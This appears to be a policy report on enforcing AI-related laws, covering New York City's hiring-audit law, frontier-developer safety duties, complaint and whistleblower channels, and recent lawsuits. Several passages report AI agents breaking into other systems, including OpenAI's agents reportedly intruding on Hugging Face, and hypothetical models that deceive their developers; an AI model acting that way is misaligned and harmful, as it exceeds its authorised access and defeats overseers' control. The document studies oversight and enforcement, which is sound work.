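In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance. Acting as job seekers, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

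It would be easy to read these numbers as a compliance rate of about 5%, but the researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. The employer may:

- not use a covered type of tool at all;
- use one but not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool is out of scope;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but choose not to publish it;
- send its notices by email or post;
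- have published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are lawful. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They could count the employers that showed they complied, but not those that broke the law, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% may not apply to the rest of the city.

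Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. The law had changed this employer's practice, but its website would look the same as if it were in breach. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

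Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry, interviewed for a companion study, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. This may have been sensible, because a low published ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost far more than the city's fine. The published ratios are consistent with employers hiding bad results, but *Null Compliance* can't prove that they did, and favorable results could also come from poor measurement.

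A few changes to the law would have made these breaches easier to find. The city could have required every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why its tool is out of scope. Filing neither would then be suspicious, and investigators could test whether a statement was true. The city could also have required employers to send their audits directly to the agency, so that they could not choose whether officials saw a bad result. It did not keep a central register even of the audits that employers published.

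### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. To test the complaint system, the auditors called 311, the city's general line for questions and complaints, about automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls were misrouted and never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that city staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the others on the main findings.

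The department's website gave no explicit instructions for complaining about hiring tools. The department's complaint records often left out the subject or outcome, and most of the test calls did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools.

The department had received very few real complaints, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the City Council much the same in June 2025. The low number reveals little about compliance. Suppose that one affected applicant in ten realizes that software screened the application, one in ten of those knows about the law, and one in ten of those calls 311. If a quarter of the calls get through, the department will hear from one affected applicant in 4,000. The first three figures are invented, but an applicant has to pass every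 one of these steps before a complaint reaches the department.

The department also tried inspection on a small scale, reviewing 32 companies and finding one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which Timko and Schmidt say concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. No court or agency had confirmed these violations, and one company may account for several of them. If all 17 were real and included the department's one finding, the department's review caught about 6% of them. At that rate, a company that was certain to be reviewed and was in breach every day of the year would expect to pay about $32,000 of the $547,500 maximum.

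The choice of companies further weakened the review. The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit could not be on the list, although its breach would have been more serious than a missing number in a published table.

Better inspections would have required technical help. The department had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to advise it on whether a tool was covered and whether an audit met the requirements, but seldom asked for that advice. According to DLA Piper, it also did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook" when it reviewed the companies. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the commissioner told the Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or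 discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first".

Accounts differ on whether the law was partly to blame. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The auditors' reading looks stronger, since the department reviewed companies without waiting for complaints. Even so, reading published documents is a much weaker form of inspection than demanding a company's internal records.

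### What the city has done since

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better records, regular checks that employers had renewed their annual audits, more technical advice, and investigations that included interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

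The agency rejected recommendations to research why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding breaches without them, and fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some. These recommendations would have done the most to correct its reliance on complaints. If an agency takes few complaints as a sign of compliance and doesn't look further, it has no way to discover that it is wrong.

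The department has since become much more active in other fields. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead it. The department's patrol oversight has included visits to grocery stores to check for overcharging and to employment agencies to check whether they were cheating job seekers, which Levine (2026) described to the Council in February in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A. A. Levine*. His May budget statement, also titled *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), put the department's authorized staff at 561, the most in its history, though it had filled only 409 of the posts.

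The same statement lists a long series of cases, including $5 million from three delivery apps that had underpaid workers and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules, but none under Local Law 144. McCubbins and Schwartz's assumption about credit may help explain this, even for an agency that now favors patrols. A wage case wins money for hundreds of workers, who know which agency helped them, while a successful case under Local Law 144 may produce only a table of impact ratios on a corporate website.

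The hiring law could still become an enforcement priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasized enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It also describes a new Research and Analytics Division that will help the department handle complicated investigations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

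None of these accounts reports a fine under Local Law 144. The city may have imposed one anyway, since a small settlement could have escaped notice. But a fine that other employers haven't heard about can't deter them the way a neighbor's fine deterred the paper mills. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation was still telling employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

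### Which frontier breaches an outsider can see

Frontier developers are much easier to monitor than New York's employers in one respect, because there are so few of them. One official with a list of companies and a calendar could check every published framework and model report in a few days. But many of the other duties concern events inside a company, which the official could not check by visiting more websites. The table separates public evidence from evidence that requires access.

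| Duty | What an outsider can see | What only an insider or inspector can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it is online and addresses the required topics | Whether the company redacted more than the law allows |
| Publish a report with each new model | Whether the report appeared on time | Whether its account of the risk assessments matches the records |
| Follow the framework | Missed public commitments, such as a promised publication | Whether staff ran the promised tests and acted on the results |
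| Keep model weights secure | A theft, if the stolen weights appear in public | Who has access, whether the controls work and whether anyone has got past them |
| Report serious incidents | Some incidents that affect people outside the company | Incidents confined to the company, and whether it reported any incident on time |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Almost nothing, since the summaries are confidential | Whether a summary is missing (the receiving agency) or inaccurate (company staff) |
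| Make no misleading safety statements | The statement itself | Most of the facts that would show it to be false |

Skipped internal testing is the clearest case of a breach that outsiders may never notice. Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of tests on whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and managers stop the tests after four days to meet a release date. Customers get the model sooner, and the company saves money. Nobody is hurt if the model turns out to be harmless, but if it is dangerous, the first outside sign could be the catastrophe that the tests were supposed to prevent. Outside researchers can test the released model and may find that it gives dangerous answers, but their results can't prove whether the company ran its own tests.

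Lapses in weight security can also be hard to see from outside. A company could give 2,000 employees access to files that its framework reserves for 50, and its public products wouldn't change. A thief who copied the weights would have no reason to announce it. Even if the company discovered the theft, it might keep it secret, since state law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. An authority that waits for incident reports would therefore learn little about how well companies protect their weights.

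Null compliance also arises among smaller developers. Outsiders can usually only estimate whether a company's training passed the compute threshold, so when a little-known developer releases a capable model without a transparency report, they may not know whether it broke the law or stayed below the threshold. This test is still easier to apply than New York City's, which depends on how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, because an official who obtains the company's computing records can settle the question. State legislators could avoid most such inquiries by requiring any developer near the threshold to report its total training compute to the authority.

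Breaches of the hidden duties can be found only from inside the company. The EU's AI Office can inspect a company without waiting for a complaint. Illinois will rely on annual audits, though the company will choose and pay the auditor, which creates its own problems. California and New York require no audit, so their attorneys general will depend more on employees who are willing to talk. Some AI researchers clearly are. At the City Council hearing that The Chief covered, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, called the industry's approach "extremely reckless". But a general warning like this is not enough to bring a case under a framework law. An investigator would need to know which promised test the company skipped, for which model and on what date.

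An auditor or inspector will need the same details, and poor record-keeping can make them impossible to recover. The state laws' requirement to keep unredacted documents for five years helps with the first row of the table but not with the third or fourth. Regulators with rule-making power, such as New York's new office, could look for ways to require dated logs of each promised test, including tests that staff cut short, and of every change in who can access the model weights. Each year, inspectors could then choose a sample of those logs themselves and compare it with the company's framework. New York City's check of 32 companies shows the limits of inspecting only what companies have chosen to publish.

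## Who has a reason to complain

An authority that relies on complaints to learn about skipped tests or loose security needs someone who knows about the breach and has a reason to report it. Few people know about such breaches, and most of them work for the company. A *complainant*, meaning anyone outside the authority who reports a suspected breach or sues over it, may be a victim, a rival, an employee or a campaign group. Some complainants stand to gain millions of dollars from a successful case, while others would benefit only from a slight improvement in safety.

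### Large groups and small ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Suppose an action costs C and is worth V to a whole group, and one member gets a fraction F of that benefit. That member gains by acting alone only if FV is greater than C. Someone's share may be big enough in a small group, but nobody's is in a very large one. Since members benefit whether or not they contribute, each has a reason to leave the work to others.

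Suppose a developer skipped a safety test, and making it run the test would reduce the expected harm to Americans by $1 billion. Documenting the breach well enough to persuade an attorney general would cost $50,000. The benefit is 20,000 times the cost, but it comes to about $3 for each of 340 million people, so no one who thinks only of their own gain will spend the $50,000.

Olson saw two ways for a group to get its members to contribute. It can compel them, as governments do with taxes, or it can offer *selective incentives*, which only contributors receive. He argued that many American doctors joined their medical association for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and that its political power was a by-product. Rewards for whistleblowers and a right to sue for damages are also selective incentives.

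The political scientist James Q. Wilson used similar reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) to predict who will fight over a policy. He asked whether its benefits and costs each fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples in the table are new.

| Benefits go to | Costs fall on | Wilson's term | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Copyright rules for training data |
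| A few | Many | Client politics | An exemption from liability for AI developers |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Catastrophic-risk duties for frontier developers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A rule that every business must label its chatbots |

Duties to reduce catastrophic risk give everyone a little protection at a high cost to a few companies. Wilson thought such laws could pass if a "policy entrepreneur" used a scandal or crisis to rouse the public, as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Enforcement is harder to sustain because it takes years, and the companies still have their lawyers after the public has moved on to other worries.

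Who has a reason to complain about a violation can also change over time. A developer's security lapse poses a small risk to everyone until hackers or runaway AI agents exploit it to damage a particular company, which then has a strong reason of its own to complain. Complaints should therefore be most common after a harm has occurred and rarest while they could still prevent it.

### Complainants with something to gain

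Copyright owners have a strong motive to complain and a good legal route. US law lets a court award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, without proof of financial loss. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* describes a settlement over pirated books that is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. It includes about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, who therefore had an incentive of their own to organize the case. This helps explain how thousands of scattered writers came to act together. In another case, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley are seeking nearly $50 million from Anthropic, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*.

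Copyright owners can often gather evidence themselves by prompting a model to reproduce their work, and website operators can check their own server logs. Reddit's case against Anthropic concerns 100,000 alleged visits by automated programs, and the judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Someone trying to prove that a biological-weapons test ended ten days early has no similar record to use as evidence.

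People and companies injured by an AI system also have a reason to complain, but they usually know only what happened to them. A hacked company can show that an agent entered its servers but may not know which promise in the developer's framework, if kept, would have prevented this. It can still sue under ordinary law without proving a breach of the framework, so the framework laws are less useful to victims than one might expect.

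Victims may also prefer not to sue. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a public interest law group filed the first suit, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), wants the court to prevent a repeat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's computer crime law and on a 2026 statute that bars defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The computer crime law gives the owner or lessee of a hacked system the right to sue, so a group that is neither may struggle to show that it can bring the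 claim.

Users complain about what they notice. A proposed class action over how Anthropic advertised usage limits for its chatbot, Claude, survived an attempt to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Subscribers can easily tell when they run out of messages, but not whether the model went through every promised test.

Some customers have reason to oppose caution. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Such a suit could discourage developers from agreeing on joint safety measures. Legislators who want companies to coordinate on safety should therefore specify which agreements antitrust law allows.

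Rival developers are better placed to detect breaches because they employ people who can judge a technical report and they hire each other's staff. They also gain if a competitor has to delay a release. US false-advertising law lets a company sue a competitor over misleading marketing claims if the company can show that it lost business as a result. But there are only a few large frontier developers, each with its own framework, and one that reports a competitor for skipping a test invites the same scrutiny. Rivals therefore seem more likely to complain about unequal treatment, such as an authority's leniency toward a company that never published a framework, than about a lapse they may have committed themselves.

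### Three ways to complain in Brussels

The EU has set up separate channels for the public, for companies that build on other companies' models, and for insiders, but only some cover the duties of frontier developers.

Anyone can use the public channel, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists consumers and public interest organizations among those eligible. However, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints only about AI systems, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. It excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. A campaign group can use the tool to report that a chatbot fails to identify itself as AI, but not that its developer skipped a risk evaluation. The Act also requires model providers to have a copyright policy, but copyright owners, who have the most reason to police that duty, have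 no formal complaint route under the Act. They can still write to the AI Office or sue under national copyright law.

Complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 go through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A *downstream provider* is a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, such as a firm that sells a legal assistant running on someone else's model. The company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement.

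These companies have a direct interest in some duties, such as the model provider's duty to give them technical information, and they notice when they don't receive it. They know much less about the provider's internal evaluations or security. To complain, they must also give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused provider can gain access to it when preparing a defense. A startup that depends on one supplier for its whole product will hesitate to complain, while larger customers with several suppliers have less to fear.

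A campaign group may be able to get around the restriction by putting a product on the EU market, even a simple one, built on the model it worries about. It could then argue that it is a downstream provider, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the product was genuine. The Commission could avoid that question by opening the channel to nonprofits with a record of work on AI safety.

The third channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is for people with a professional connection to a provider. They can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the tool has been open since November 2025, and employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it. The AI Office should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

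EU law has protected these whistleblowers from retaliation only since August 2, 2026. It helps people employed in Europe most, but much of the relevant staff works in California. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that Americans may need to follow a separate procedure with the US securities regulator to be protected in the US. For an engineer in San Francisco, anonymity may be the main reason to use the tool, although a detailed report about a test can identify its source if only six people worked on that test.

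None of the Commission's pages on the three channels gives a count of submissions. The Commission should publish one, broken down by article of the Act. If there were almost no complaints about risk evaluations, the AI Office would know that it has to look for those breaches itself. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first information requests three weeks after gaining its powers, so it has not always waited for complaints.

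### Employees, and whether to pay them

Employees have the best information of any complainant and often the most to lose. SB 53 protects reports that safety staff make to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law when they report a violation to the government. Illinois's amended Whistleblower Act doesn't specify who must receive a report, so it may even protect someone who goes to the press.

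The first official figures on use should come from California's attorney general, whom SB 53 requires to publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees starting in January 2027. A low number of reports would be ambiguous for the same reason New York City's complaint count was.

Protection from retaliation limits what employees can lose by reporting but gives them nothing to gain. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. An AI researcher may also risk the value of unsold shares in the company and friendships on the team.

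The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers a model for paying people to take that risk. Under a program that Congress created in 2010, a whistleblower whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By the end of September 2024, the SEC had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the fiscal year ending that month, it received 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people.

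The totals show that people will report for money, but not how many would have reported without it. Dyck and his colleagues offer better evidence. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, an older law often lets whistleblowers claim a share of what the government recovers. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

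Copying the SEC's formula into the state AI laws would achieve little. The SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million, and California's maximum for one violation is exactly $1 million. Even without a threshold, the largest reward, 30% of the penalty, would be $300,000, less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year. But if a court counted 180 daily violations, a 30% reward would be $54 million. The EU pays no rewards under the AI Act, but a 10% reward on the $1.8 billion maximum fine in the earlier example would be $180 million.

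A state could instead pay a fixed reward for information that proves a serious breach, regardless of the size of the fine, and cover the whistleblower's legal costs. Illinois could fund this with the civil penalties that go to its attorney general's fund, but that fund will be empty until someone wins a case. Fees from developers would be a steadier source. Any such program would need staff to sort the tips, since even a few people can send a great many, as two did to the SEC. It would also need a secure way to handle documents that could help someone steal a model. Legislators should also reward early reports, because a reward based on the size of the fine gives an employee a reason to wait while violations add up.

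Congress has considered both protecting whistleblowers and rewarding them. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees but not reward them, while a separate Senate bill from that year proposed rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. The SEC's existing whistleblower award program could also cover some safety breaches. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about material risks, and Anthropic's amended registration statement, filed in November 2026, discusses catastrophic AI incidents. An employee who could prove that such a statement was false might qualify for an award.

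### What campaigners achieved in data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a test of Olson's theory. It gave hundreds of millions of people slightly more privacy and threatened the advertising revenue of a few large companies, so Olson would have expected few people to fight for its enforcement. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, founded a small nonprofit called noyb, short for "none of your business", to do so. It relies heavily on members' contributions.

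On May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that they forced users to consent to the use of their data. The French authority fined Google €50 million within eight months, acting on noyb's complaint and another from the campaign group La Quadrature du Net. The other three complaints went to Ireland, where Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has its European headquarters. They led to fines of €390 million over Facebook and Instagram and €5.5 million over WhatsApp, but only in January 2023. The Irish regulator had initially accepted Meta's main legal argument, but other European authorities overruled it.

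Schrems's 2013 complaint about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States took even longer. It ended in a €1.2 billion fine in May 2023, after two judgments from the EU's highest court. A frontier developer could release a dozen generations of models in that time.

The cases changed some behavior. Meta gave up its original legal argument, and by late 2023 it was offering Europeans a choice between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription, but noyb promptly challenged that too. A cheaper campaign in 2021 got faster results. The group wrote software to find unlawful cookie banners (the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking) and sent more than 500 companies draft complaints with instructions for fixing the banners. By noyb's count, companies corrected 42% of the violations within a month. The group then filed 422 formal complaints. But it also calculated that European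 authorities imposed a fine in only about 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023.

Olson's theory therefore predicted complaints poorly. A few dozen determined people produced some of the largest cases in the field. The main delay came afterward, inside the authorities. The contrast between France and Ireland suggests that the choice of authority mattered at least as much as the quality of the complaint. In 2025, the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, partly in response to such delays.

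Three features of the GDPR made this work possible, and most frontier AI rules lack them. Any affected person can complain, and can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint for three months. They can also ask a nonprofit to act for them. And much of the evidence is visible to users, so software can collect it from thousands of websites. Under the AI Act, only the AI Office enforces the duties for general-purpose models, so campaigners who find it slow cannot turn to a French authority instead.

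### The suit of November 12, 2026

Four American nonprofits, including Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco state court. They want an order barring the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

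The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
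- releasing systems that break into other people's computers;
- releasing systems that their developers could lose control of.

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger public health or interfere with the public's use of property. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes chief executives on the danger of their products. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The complaint also cites break-ins by AI agents that the companies did not intend.

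The nonprofits must first show *standing*, a sufficient stake of their own in the case. Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Voters approved Proposition 64 that year, after businesses complained that lawyers were using the law to extract money from small firms. It limits private suits to plaintiffs who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging, so fear of a catastrophe does not qualify.

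A group can meet this test by spending its own resources, even if the loss is very small. In 2012, the California Medical Association sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside Aetna's network. The association estimated that it had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to the problem, including work on a three-page guide for doctors. Lower courts rejected the claim, but the state's supreme court unanimously revived it. Evans (2023) wrote in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* that resources spent this way can count if the group was pursuing a genuine mission that it already had and would have spent them even without the lawsuit.

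The nonprofits have built their case to fit this rule. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They will eventually need records to prove it. Public Citizen has worked on other subjects for decades, so it should find this easier than its co-plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, which works mainly on AI. The defendants may also ask California's courts to reconsider the rule. In 2024, the US Supreme Court held in a case about an abortion drug that a group can't create standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose what it dislikes. That decision doesn't bind a state court applying state law, but Proposition 64 borrowed part of its test from federal law.

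Standing looks easier to establish than the case for a ban. California's legislature considered catastrophic AI risk in SB 53 and chose transparency duties over a ban, so the companies can argue that a judge should not impose one. The requested ban also covers an entire line of research, most of which has injured nobody. A court that accepted parts of the nuisance claim could still choose a narrower order, such as requiring stronger containment for agents that have already broken into other systems. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

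A more modest suit might do more to enforce the framework laws. California's Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, which private plaintiffs can ask a court to stop. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law doesn't expressly forbid such a suit, while New York and Illinois rule out private actions. A nonprofit with standing could ask a California judge to order a developer to run a test its framework promises. No court has decided whether SB 53 allows this. The plaintiff could not collect damages or a penalty, although another California law lets judges award attorney's fees to people who successfully enforce an important public right.

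### Can donors and public fear fill the gap?

One objection to Olson's theory is that these watchdog groups exist. LASST sued over the Hugging Face break-in, and the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Olson conceded that his theory explained philanthropic and ideological groups less well than economic ones. People donate because they are frightened or think it is right, and a single rich donor can pay for a complaint that 340 million people would each leave to someone else.

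This objection is strong where the evidence is public, because a donor would need to pay only one analyst to check it. Donations can also reduce the risk for insiders. LASST runs a legal defense fund for AI whistleblowers, which pays for lawyers an employee might not be able to afford.

But there are few such groups. A LASST lawyer is among the counsel in the November suit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow worked on both that case and LASST's own. If a few lawyers changed jobs or a few donors lost interest, much of this pressure could disappear, while the companies will have a financial reason to defend themselves every year.

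Donors also influence which cases get brought. A suit to stop the world's most powerful AI companies attracts attention and money. A complaint that one company gave 2,000 people access to files meant for 50 may do more to reduce risk, but it is harder to raise money for. Public fear is similarly biased toward dramatic incidents, and it usually arises after they have happened.

Money or fear may motivate outsiders to complain, but neither gives them access to internal records. noyb succeeded partly because it could collect its own evidence, whereas an AI watchdog has to wait for a leak or a court-ordered disclosure. Legislators who want to rely on watchdogs could require developers to publish the kind of dated test log that inspectors would need, with sensitive results removed. They could also give established nonprofits a right to a reasoned answer from the authority within a fixed period.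 Both measures would make good complaints easier to bring, which matters most to groups that gain nothing from winning.

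## Which duties are clear enough to enforce

A complainant with good evidence still has to show that the company broke a rule. A duty is *enforceable* here if an authority can show a breach using evidence it can obtain and a settled reading of the text. A reading is settled when a statute, a court or binding guidance has fixed it, or when the wording is so plain that the company's own lawyers would not contest it. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so for now California's attorney general has to rely mostly on plain wording.

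The table applies this test to the five kinds of duty, using invented cases.

| Duty | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish documents | A large developer has no safety framework on its website | The framework covers the security of model weights in two general sentences |
| Report to government | A model escapes control and injures someone, and company emails show that managers knew for six weeks before reporting it | A model deceives its developer, but the company decides that this did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk |
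| Follow one's own framework | The company promised a review every 12 months and has held none for 18 | The company promised "appropriate" safeguards and chose weaker ones than its rivals |
| Make no misleading statements | The company announces that outside experts tested a model, but none did | The chief executive calls a model safe, and some of the safety staff disagree |
| Keep risk acceptable (EU) | The provider did no adversarial testing at all | The provider tested thoroughly, then accepted a risk that the AI Office considers too high |

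Every kind of duty has both easy and hard cases, so the wording of a particular requirement matters more than its category. An official can check "every 12 months" against a calendar, but deciding whether a measure was "appropriate" may take days of expert testimony. Some of the easy cases are trivial, and an agency that wants a long list of wins will be drawn to them, as Stigler warned. But a false claim about outside testing could hide a serious danger and would be fairly easy to prove once an official had the company's records.

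### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 concerned a hard case of the third duty. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached High capability but could not rule it out.

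Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied.

The disputed text is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The clause therefore concerns how OpenAI's own staff use the model, although the complaint followed a public release. Misalignment here means a model working against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

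Evidence was not the main difficulty, because OpenAI's system card contained evidence about as useful as any a whistleblower could have supplied. OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

In its defense, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had intended to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

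Both sides can cite the text. The clause requiring the safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, but that column describes the risk the safeguards should reduce. OpenAI can answer that this is the only misalignment risk described there, so the safeguards have no purpose when a model lacks autonomy. A separate table also calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy has High capability in any area. For cybersecurity, that requirement would add little if High capability alone were enough.

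Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project's reading follows the wording more closely, but there is good evidence that it was not settled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but qualified this with "probably", ten months before anyone had a case to argue.

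OpenAI's interpretation also makes a breach harder to prove, because an authority would have to show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on its experts' judgment and substitute measures, including a public benchmark of computer tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found that the model made progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That suggests the model can keep working for a long time, but does not show that it could complete an attack without direction. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the clause before the release, when it could still have added the safeguards.

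The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation. An investigation could have uncovered evidence about what the clause meant as well as what OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the clause was ambiguous, so messages and drafts from before the release would show how its staff had understood it. If they had read it as the Midas Project did, the company's defense would look much weaker.

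### A second dispute over the same framework

Critics raised the clause again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so the safeguards seemed to apply even under OpenAI's narrower reading. OpenAI had explained that reading publicly, which gave critics a clearer promise to hold it to.

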